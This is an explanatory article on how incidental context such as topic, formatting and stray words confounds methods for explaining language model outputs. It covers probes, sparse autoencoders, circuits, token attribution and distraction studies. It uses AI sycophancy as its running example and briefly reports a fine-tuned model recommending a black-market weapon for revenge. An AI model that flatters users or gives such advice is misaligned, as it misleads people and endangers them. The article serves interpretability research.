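# Incidental context as a confound in explaining language model behavior

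## What counts as incidental context, and why explanations pick it up

Methods for explaining why a language model produced a particular output may point to words in the prompt, parts of the model's internal computation, or documents in its training data. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an opinion on a mediocre essay about Newton's laws, and the model replies that the essay is brilliant. A researcher uses one of these methods to find the source of the flattery, and the top-ranked item is a component that responds to physics. That component probably helped produce the reply's mentions of forces and momentum, but it may not explain the flattery, because the model might well have flattered an essay on the French Revolution just as warmly.

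Flattery here is the *behavior*, a pattern in a model's outputs that recurs across many prompts. Physics is *incidental context*, meaning content of a prompt or output that is not part of the behavior under study, such as the topic, the layout or a few stray words. Incidental context becomes a *confound* when it varies with the supposed cause, so that a researcher can mistake its effect for that cause's effect. The *query* is the text for which the researcher computes an explanation, either a prompt alone or a prompt with the model's completion.

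In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a dataset containing malicious opinions, then asked it how it would get revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law in passing. When the team used a standard method to trace the reply back to the training data, the leading themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Legal terms match the reply's asides, but none of the three themes is related to malice.

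### Tokens, activations and gradients

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called the *activation* at that layer and position. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of the research described below assumes that some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties such as topic or tone. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

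A gradient measures how fast one number would change if another changed slightly. For the physics essay, the first number might be the probability of the word "brilliant" and the second a single entry in an activation. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for every component at once. *Ablation* is a more direct test, which removes or replaces a token or component and runs the model again to measure the effect, but it requires a separate run for each component. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with two million candidate directions, far too many to ablate one by one. They instead estimate the effect of ablating a direction by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its current value and its average value. The estimate is decent only if the gradient stays roughly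 constant between those two values.

An *attribution* is a score for how much an input token, internal component or training example contributed to an output. In *steering*, the researcher instead adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model is writing, and watches how the output changes.

### Kinds of explanation

Token attribution gives every token of the prompt a score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual methods. One multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient. Occlusion masks or replaces each token and records the change in the output's probability, while LIME tries many partly deleted versions of the prompt and fits a simple model to the results. A prompt token such as "Newton" may get the highest score merely because the reply repeats it.

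A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's state. The researcher gathers activations from texts with and without the property and fits a direction that separates the two groups. That direction can reflect any difference between the groups, including ones the researcher did not intend to measure. For example, if a probe for flattery is trained on flattering replies that mostly concern student essays and candid replies that mostly concern software, topic will separate the groups about as well as flattery does.

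A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an *SAE feature*, or latent. Nobody chooses in advance what a feature represents, so researchers name it afterwards, often by reading the texts on which it is most active. If those texts all happen to be physics homework, "physics" is the natural label, regardless of what the feature does.

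A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. To find one, researchers commonly replace a component's activation with the value it takes on an altered prompt and measure how much the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines a component's importance as the expected value of this effect over all the prompts that represent a behavior. Researchers can only estimate that value from a sample of prompts, which they often generate by filling the slots in a *template*, a fixed sentence frame for one task. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes; for circuits, it is the share of the model's behavior that the circuit reproduces. A circuit can be faithful on one template even if some of its components or connections are included only because of that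 template's wording.

Training data attribution looks for the training examples that pushed a model toward an output. Its main tool is the *influence function*, which estimates how an output would change if one training example had more or less weight. The calculation normally starts from one string of tokens, and Kowal and colleagues argue that this biases the results toward training text with similar wording. No single string captures a behavior like sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that a training example may score high for a query with some property because the two share a different feature that merely co-occurs with that property.

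Prompt experiments need no access to the model's internals. The researcher edits one element of the prompt to make a *counterfactual prompt*, runs the model again and compares the outputs.

### Three situations behind the same answer

When the explanation is "physics", the topic may have changed the output. Perhaps the model flatters physics students more than historians. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that task-irrelevant context, including strings of meaningless pseudo-words, flipped models' individual answers, changes that did not show up in overall accuracy. If the topic did affect the response to the essay, the explanation is correct but incomplete, and a researcher who filters out physics as a nuisance discards a finding.

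Another possibility is that the physics component had no effect on the output and the method credited it anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which token attribution, probes, SAEs and circuit discovery all produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialized copy of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. Presumably the probe picked up traces of the words, since even a random network computes different numbers for different words. Recovering a property from activations with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model computes or uses that property.

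Agreement among attribution methods also doesn't establish that their explanations are correct. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored SAE features with several attribution methods and then measured the features' effects directly through ablation and steering. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects.

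Content may also correlate with the label in the researcher's own dataset. *CG-Probes* (2026), for example, studies probes that grade patients' questions. Questions about liver metastases are easy to tell apart from questions about parking, so a probe can predict the grade from the topic without detecting what the grade was supposed to measure.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) use an image classifier to show how accurate a probe can be when it relies on such correlations. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and buildings, and then trained a second probe for each kind. The second probe's "positive" examples were pictures that did not contain the object but that the first probe had mistaken for it. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions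 of the two sets of probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The figures may not carry over to language models, because the experiment used images and each probe learned from only 50 positive and 50 negative examples. But in language models too, high accuracy does not establish that a probe detects the intended concept rather than something correlated with it.

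Different tests separate these situations. Ablating the physics component shows whether it affected the reply. Swapping the essay's subject shows whether the topic affected the flattery. To find out whether the dataset is at fault, the researcher has to build another one in which topic and label are uncorrelated.

### Incidental to which behavior

If the researcher had asked why the reply mentions momentum, the answer would have been physics, and the flattery would have been incidental. Context is always incidental relative to a behavior that somebody has defined. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how researchers use the related term "spurious correlation". In statistics it means a correlation that is not causal, but very few of the papers they read relied on that definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation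 was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm. Bell and Wang conclude that a correlation's desirability is "not a fixed statistical property but a situated judgment". Their stock example is a classifier that recognizes cows partly by the grass around them. Grass is a good clue in most photographs, but relying on it counts as a fault because the developer wanted a classifier that also works in the desert.

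The definition of sycophancy affects what an explanation of it should leave out. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as an answer change caused by the user stating a belief. Agreement as such is then incidental, because a model that would have given the same answer anyway has not been sycophantic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts a reply as sycophantic when it agrees with a false claim. Agreement as such is incidental here too. In 29% of the candid examples in the training data, the user is right and the model honestly agrees, so a probe that detects only agreement gets them wrong.

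If a model has picked up the same false belief as the user, its agreement is sycophantic under the definition in *Probing and Steering* but not under the one in *THESIS-MoE*. An explanation that identified the model's own mistaken belief would therefore explain sycophancy only under the first definition.

### Averaging, contrasts and edited prompts

Three controls recur in the cases that follow, and a little algebra shows what each can do. Write the attribution score that a method gives to some component on query *q* as

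score(*q*) = *b* + *t*(*q*) + *e*(*q*)

where *b* is the behavior part, the same for every query that shows the behavior; *t*(*q*) is the topic part, standing in for all incidental context; and *e*(*q*) is noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits benchmark scores into a mean and a random part in much the same way, and the statistics carry over.

Suppose *b* is 1 and the topic part averages zero with a standard deviation of 3, and ignore the noise for now. If the topic parts follow a bell curve, about 37% of queries will give a negative score to a component that promotes flattery. *Aggregation*, or averaging scores over many independent queries, divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of queries. With 36 queries it falls to 3/6, or 0.5, so the true value of 1 is two standard deviations above zero. Halving it to 0.25 would take 144 queries.

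A ratio of 3 is high compared with what Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They measured how much the scores of connections vary from prompt to prompt. With exact interventions, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean, and with a fast gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. But their prompts came from narrow tasks with rigid wording, and topics in ordinary conversation vary a good deal more.

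Researchers also usually rank thousands of components and read the top of the list. An average that is precise enough to judge one component can be far too noisy for this. Suppose 1,000 other components have nothing to do with flattery (*b* = 0) but have topic parts with the same spread, independent of one another. On one query, the largest of their scores will typically be near 10. After 36 queries, the highest average among them is still about 1.6, which outranks the real cause, and it takes roughly 95 queries to bring that figure down to 1.

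All of this assumes that the queries are independent. Miller shows that on a reading benchmark where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. In the example, 36 queries in six batches, each on a single topic, count as only six queries for the topic part. The standard deviation is then about 1.2 instead of 0.5.

Now suppose every query is medical. Part of *t*(*q*) is then the same for every query. If that part is 2 and the behavior part is 1, the average settles on 3, and adding queries makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) contains an equivalent result for model evaluations. Variation from randomly sampled items shrinks as a researcher adds items, but the contribution of anything held fixed, such as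 the choice of scoring model, does not. In Messing's simulations, naive 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) produced the effect on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built steering directions from averaged activations, once with a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic cluster. The skewed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed average still contained the concept.

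That repair required topic labels. A *matched contrast* does without them. It is a pair of inputs or completions made alike in everything except the property under study, for instance a flattering and a candid reply to the same essay. Subtracting one score from the other gives

score(*q*, flattering) − score(*q*, candid) = *b* + *e* − *e*′

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the topic part, which appears in both, even on a single query and even if every query is medical. The difference is noisier than either score, because it contains the noise from both. If each noise term has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has one of about 1.4, which averaging over pairs then reduces. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do both, subtracting the scores for two completions of the same prompt and then averaging over many pairs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise derives a direction for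 sycophancy from pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. If every query is medical and there are no pairs, the alternative is to add queries about law, cooking and physics, so that the topic part varies and averaging can shrink it.

A counterfactual prompt applies the same logic to the model's outputs instead of to attribution scores. The researcher replaces the physics essay with a history essay of similar quality and checks whether the model still praises the essay. If it does, physics was not needed for the flattery, though the test does not show which component was responsible.

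Each control can fail. Averaging requires varied queries, and *b* must mean the same thing in all of them, with one mechanism behind the behavior. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. When that happens, an average describes a mixture of circuits.

Contrasts need pairs that differ in only one way. If the flattering replies are also longer, the difference includes a length part, and averaging preserves it along with *b*. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) documents this problem in a task where models judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradiction items, success almost always meant that the model had output the label "contradiction", and failure that it had output "entailment".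 Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's therefore captured a preference between two labels rather than skill at the task. Subtraction also works only if the topic and behavior parts add up, so it fails for a component that promotes flattery only in physics essays, which has no separate topic part to cancel.

Editing a prompt to make a counterfactual can change more than the feature being tested. A history essay differs from a physics essay in vocabulary, probably in length, and perhaps in quality. Deleting a user's opinion to see whether the model's answer changes also shortens the prompt and may make the question read oddly. *THESIS-MoE* instead keeps the question in place and neutralizes the opinion, which comes closer to changing only the opinion.

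## When irrelevant text really changes a model's answer

Text unrelated to a question can still be a cause of the model's answer, as the pseudo-words in *The Illusion of Robustness* were.

### Pseudo-words before exam questions

The researchers generated 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "qzdk", and discarded any that appear too often in English. From these they built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Eight models, among them GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, answered each question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level.

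Overall accuracy usually changed little. GPT-5.5's changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. The researchers also averaged the absolute change per question, which adds gains and losses together, and subtracted the amount expected from random variation between samples. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 scored 78% with or without the pseudo-words, yet the average absolute change was 4.3 points. Losses on some questions must therefore have lowered its overall accuracy by about 2.2 points, and gains on others raised it by the same amount. On GPQA, the same calculation gives roughly 4 points of gains and 7 of losses for Mistral Large 3, and about 11 points of gains and fewer than 3 of losses for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

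Most questions were hardly affected. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. GPT-4.1 lost an average of 19.7 points on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, and Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 on its worst tenth of GPQA questions.

Some of the individual changes look absurd. When asked for 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 20 without the pseudo-words, but with them it added 11 and 9 and got 19. When asked for a vowel with no vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z without the pseudo-words and correctly chose E with them.

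An explanation that attributes the answer 19 to the pseudo-words could be correct, but it would reveal very little about how GPT-5.4 does arithmetic. It also would not help predict which questions irrelevant text disturbs in other models, because the mean correlation between two models' per-question changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. Sampling noise does not explain this lack of correlation, since within a single model the changes in one half of the samples correlated well with those in the other half (0.73 on average). Questions on which GPT-5.4 was already unsure tended to change more, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the context would help or hurt.

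The length of the context matters too. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to destabilize some answers. The damage in GPT-5.4's worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's leveled off after 100. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those at 10,000. So a longer context disturbed different questions rather than just amplifying the same effect.

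Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the effect of irrelevant text. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its average absolute change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss in its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability. Going from medium to high brought no further improvement in its worst tenth, and irrelevant text still badly hurt its performance on some questions. Calculation errors largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

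### Deleting one word from a causal question

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, deleted words already in the prompt instead of adding artificial ones such as pseudo-words. They used CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from templates. Each question describes in words which variables influence which, and most give some probabilities. The team asked GPT-5.2 each question in a set 100 times. Then, for each token in the question, they removed only that token and asked the question another 100 times.

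GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On a second question, nearly identical apart from the variable names, its accuracy was only 8%, and deleting any one of many seemingly unimportant tokens raised it to nearly 100%. An accuracy of 8% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the model was consistently giving the wrong answer before the deletion.

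Removing information the problem requires often had much less effect. When Clarke and colleagues took out the background conditions and the description of the causal structure, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They then removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The team concludes that the models are probably exploiting superficial patterns in CLadder's questions, which may have been in their training data. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as the question's length and the first two probabilities, reached 87% accuracy.

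The benchmark as a whole supports that conclusion well, but the single-word result is harder to interpret. Deleting "hard" leaves the fragment "-working", so the model may have reacted to the broken grammar or to the missing word. The experiment also appears to have used GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. In that setting the model got 74.9% of questions of this type right, compared with 99.1% at medium reasoning effort, so reasoning might remove much of the brittleness. Still, a method that scores the tokens of a prompt, the subject of the next section, could correctly rank "hard" highest for this question, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from that ranking that GPT-5.2's causal reasoning depends on the word.

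### Why words in the context become more likely

Part of the mechanism is a tendency to repeat. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses it as a difference of logarithms. For a token *w*, a context *c* and a question *q*,

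change(*w*) = log P(*w* | *c*, *q*) − log P(*w* | *q*)

and the claim is that this change is positive on average over pairs of contexts and questions. It may be negative for a particular pair.

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple facts. Before the prompt "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", for example, they put a related statement (bananas are white on the inside), an unrelated one (the capital of Canada is Ottawa), a false one (bananas are green on the inside) or a single random word, such as "Promotion". This typically made the models 10 to 100 times more likely to answer with the word from the added text. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the effect depends partly on meaning.

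A random word's probability can rise a hundredfold and still be small because it starts so low. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of a random word rose from about 0.03% to 0.35%, while that of the correct answer fell from 38% to 34%. Entrainment is therefore most likely to change an answer when the context contains a plausible rival, such as another city. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters from an older family, Cerebras-GPT. The largest resisted false statements about four times as well as the smallest, but its boost to random tokens was more than twice as strong.

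To find the parts of the model responsible, Niu and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Testing heads one at a time would miss those that work together, and there are far too many combinations to try. The team instead gave every head a switch and let an optimizer set all the switches at once. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they used a technique called differentiable masking. Each switch has an adjustable parameter that sets how likely the head is to be off. The model runs with the switches fully on or off, but the optimizer computes gradients as if they could take any value in between. It then looks for the settings that minimize

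loss = logit(distracting word) − logit(correct word) + λ × (average switch-off probability)

where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The last term penalizes switching off many heads, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For questions about capital cities, the search picked out 36 heads. On held-out questions with a distracting context, switching off these heads increased the correct answer's logit lead over the distractor from 7.69 to 13.20. In one example, the context stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. Switching off the heads moved "Berlin" from the model's second choice to its 53rd, and "Moscow" from its fourth to its 68th. The model became only slightly worse at arithmetic, translation and spelling correction.

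The gap without any context was 10.76, so switching off the heads did more than undo the distraction. It also widened the gap slightly, to 11.62, when there was no context to copy from. This is unsurprising, because the loss favors any set of heads whose removal separates the two words, whatever else those heads do. Repeated searches also selected different heads. Five runs on the same relation selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. That overlap is far above chance, but too low to treat the list from any single run as definitive.

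Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as country and capital, because searching on each relation returned a different set of heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, dispute this. In the same model, they searched on 19 relations separately and also on a mixture of all 19. They scored each set of 80 heads by how much of the damage its removal repaired, with 1 meaning all of it. The set from the mixture scored 1.46, and the relation-specific sets averaged 1.40. Heads that only a few searches had found scored 0.08. Relation-specific sets did work best on their own relation, so the relation makes some difference. But much of the apparent specificity came from searching on one relation at a time, which made the topic of the prompts look like part of the mechanism.

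### Heads that weaken the right answer

Copying can't fully explain why irrelevant text changes a model's answer. Pseudo-words are almost never candidate answers, so making them more likely should not change an answer from 20 to 19. Copying also doesn't explain why the correct answer's own logit falls. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, even though the added sentence contains no competing answer.

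Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for heads behind this loss in five open models. They ran each prompt with and without an irrelevant passage and gave every head *h* a score:

intrusion(*h*) = average of [attention to the irrelevant text × drop in direct support for the correct answer]

Direct support measures how far the head's output points toward the answer token, and a rise in support counts as a drop of zero. A head scores highly only if it both attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer than before. The team calls the top scorers *intrusion heads*.

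The researchers then split each head's output into what came from the irrelevant text and what came from the rest of the prompt. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words like "computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads passed on less information from the question. A researcher who looked only for components that directly suppress the right answer would have missed this effect.

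The team blocked about ten of these heads in each model from attending to the context while the model produced its answer. They chose the heads using simple factual questions and kept the same ones for four harder tasks. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractions. On HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from two passages, eight irrelevant paragraphs cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. When the researchers repeated the search on each task, they found nearly the same ten heads, which suggests that the heads are not tied to one topic or format.

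It is less clear whether intrusion heads are separate from the heads that use helpful context. Kukreja and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they draw a correct answer out of a passage that contains it. Depending on the model, 3 to 6 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 intrusion heads. Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. The ten heads in the test look separate partly because the team had first excluded the heads that used helpful context most strongly. Blocking the full top 20 instead recovered only about 30% of the lost accuracy. When a prompt contained both a useful and a useless passage, blocking a selected set of 20 heads from all of the context made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

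The evidence that intrusion heads are distinct from entrainment heads is weaker. None of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published for capital cities is among Llama's top 20 intrusion heads, but the overlap expected by chance is only 0.7 heads. The two groups are therefore not the same, but they could still be modestly connected.

### Measuring the effect over questions and samples

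Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. If a researcher samples one answer with the irrelevant text and one without, exactly one will be right half the time, even when the text has no effect. With 20 samples in each condition, the difference between the two accuracies still has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A researcher who picks the most striking case from 500 questions is even more likely to be misled, since the most striking cases are partly due to chance.

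*The Illusion of Robustness* measures the size of this selection effect. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4 lost the most, the raw loss was 36.8 points, but resampling the answers given without any context produced an apparent loss of 10.6 points. When the researchers used half of the samples to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, the loss was 29.0 points, so most of the raw loss was real.

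The effect of the pseudo-words, like the topic part *t*(*q*) in the earlier equation, often averages out to nearly zero across questions. Testing whether irrelevant text matters therefore requires averaging the absolute changes as well. The same applies to incidental features of an agent's environment, which a later section covers.

Clarke and colleagues' 100 runs per deletion are enough to establish that removing "hard" changed GPT-5.2's answer to one question. To find out whether the word generally affects the model's answers to causal questions, a researcher would have to delete it from many questions that contain it, and delete comparable words from others. GPT-5.2 responded so differently to two nearly identical questions that the effect may well disappear when averaged across many.

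## Scoring the words of a prompt by their effect on the output

Before scoring the words of a prompt, a researcher has to choose which part of the output to explain. Suppose a student describes an essay to a chatbot in three sentences: "My essay is about Newton's laws", "I worked on it for weeks" and "I really hope you like it". The model replies that the essay sounds like a brilliant account of momentum. The two personal sentences may well deserve the highest scores if the researcher wants to explain the word "brilliant". But if the researcher wants to explain the whole reply, the sentence about Newton's laws can easily score higher, because without it the model probably wouldn't have mentioned momentum.

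### Deleting parts of the prompt

The most direct method is *leave-one-out*, which removes one token or sentence at a time and scores it by how much the probability of the original output falls. Here are invented probabilities for "brilliant", with the topic sentence always present. The last column gives the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Personal sentences kept | Probability of "brilliant" | Log-odds |
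|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 2.20 |
| Either one alone | 85% | 1.73 |
| Neither | 15% | −1.73 |

Deleting either sentence alone causes a drop of only 5 percentage points, because the remaining sentence makes up for most of the loss. Both sentences therefore get low scores, even though deleting them together causes a drop of 75 points. An incidental phrase whose deletion caused a 6-point drop would rank above both.

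Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, reduce this problem by deleting many sentences at once. Their method, ContextCite, keeps or drops each sentence at random, measures the log-odds of the original output, and repeats this for several random subsets. It then fits a linear equation,

log-odds of the output ≈ constant + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

where *v* is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is not. The weights *w* are the scores. If every combination in the example is equally common, the weight of "I worked on it for weeks" is its average effect with and without the other personal sentence. Those effects are 0.46 and 3.47, so the weight is about 2.0, more than four times the leave-one-out figure. A topic sentence with no effect on "brilliant" gets zero. The equation is still only an approximation. It predicts a 27% chance of "brilliant" with neither personal sentence,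 when the true figure is 15%, because the two effects overlap instead of adding up.

ContextCite fits the equation with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. LASSO suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it needs few runs. For one context of 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. Incidental sentences with small chance effects tend to get a weight of zero, but so do real causes with small effects. On summarization and question answering, ContextCite with 32 runs predicted the effect of deleting sentences at least as well as gradients, attention weights or similarity of meaning between each sentence and the output.

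The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues can also score a single statement instead of the whole response. This matters a great deal for incidental content, because a whole-response score can hide its effect. Suppose deleting the topic sentence cuts the probability of "momentum" from 40% to 2%. The log-probability of the whole reply then falls by log 20, or 3.0. Deleting both personal sentences lowers it by only 1.8. The topic sentence about Newton therefore gets the higher score, and the explanation omits the flattery.

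Deletion can also leave broken text, as "-working" did in the previous section, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* offers an alternative that averages over possible replacements for the word:

score = log P(reply | prompt) − log Σ P(*w* | rest of prompt) × P(reply | prompt with *w*)

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary but gives implausible replacements little weight, so the score depends mostly on grammatical substitutes. The redundancy problem remains, though. If the rest of the prompt makes a word nearly certain, the most likely replacement is the word itself, and the word's score will be close to zero no matter how much the model relies on it.

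### Gradients and the choice of baseline

With gradients, the researcher doesn't have to run the model once per deletion, since a single backward pass covers every token's input vector. The researcher then turns each token's gradient into a single score, commonly by taking its length or by multiplying it with the input vector. The choice of method can reverse a token's ranking. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the name "eastwood" scores highest of all tokens by gradient length and lowest by gradient times input.

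A gradient can also miss a cause that has already had its full effect. Imagine that a token's input is a single number, and that the output rises along with it up to 1 and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although an input of 0 would have produced a much lower output. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by starting from a baseline *b*, moving in a straight line to the real input *x*, and averaging the gradient along the way:

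score = (*x* − *b*) × average gradient between *b* and *x*

From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the entire rise. From a baseline of 1.5, the path is flat and the score is 0. Both scores are correct, but the first compares the input with an input of 0 and the second compares it with a slightly smaller input.

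Integrated gradients needs a baseline that represents missing input, and text has no obvious one. Researchers use a vector of zeros, the average word vector, or a special token for masked or missing text. A token whose vector equals the baseline always scores zero, even if it affects the output. Most points on the path from the baseline to the prompt also don't correspond to any word, so the method runs the model on unnatural inputs too.

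In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested another apparently minor choice, whether to explain an output token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. He computed integrated gradients for each of these targets on 120 factual questions, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The three resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. The scores should add up to the change in the target between baseline and input. For the raw score, the median error was 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps, mainly because the model switches abruptly between sub-networks along the path between them. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in ranked order did more damage than deleting them in random order for 91% of targets.

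### Attention weights and sinks

Attention weights require the least extra computation, because the model already computes them. Each attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. A simple score for a token is its average weight over all heads.

An attention head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Much of the weight goes to *attention sinks*, tokens that attract heavy attention but carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists the first token of the text, strong delimiters and words with little meaning as typical sinks. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Averaging attention over heads therefore raises the scores of incidental tokens merely because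 of their position or their role as punctuation. How much this matters depends on the model. In the ContextCite tests, average attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives every head its own coefficient:

score of a sentence = Σ (coefficient of head × attention from head to sentence)

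AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples by hiding random parts of each prompt 32 times and choosing the values that best predict the effect on the output. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new prompt afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. On three models, AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate equation to many ablations of each prompt, even where average attention failed. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

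In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a report on a football game. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the answer, whereas average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. However, the team both trained AT2 to predict the effects of ablations and graded it on ablations, so the evaluation would not detect any distortion that comes from removing text.

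### Template tokens and the model's own words

A chatbot's software wraps each message in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the system prompt and each turn begin and end. In Nguyen's 120 questions, these markers received 36% of the total absolute score. Much of that went to the marker that opens the text, which is a typical sink. The model's own earlier words received 29%, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The markers are the same for every question, so they can't explain why the model answered one question differently from another.

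Many researchers remove such tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out special tokens when rescaling scores, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. This makes the rankings easier to read, but it assumes that tokens without meaning have no effect. Bastings and colleagues cite classifiers that learned to ignore most of a film review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A filter that dropped the slash would remove part of the cause. It is safer to report the share of the total score that falls on structural tokens and rank the other tokens separately, and safer still to change the formatting and see whether the output changes.

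The model's own earlier words also affect its output. A chatbot that has written "What a" is likely to continue with praise, so those two words may receive most of the credit for "brilliant". Nguyen points out that this correctly explains the next word but misrepresents how the prompt led to the reply. When he held the model's earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

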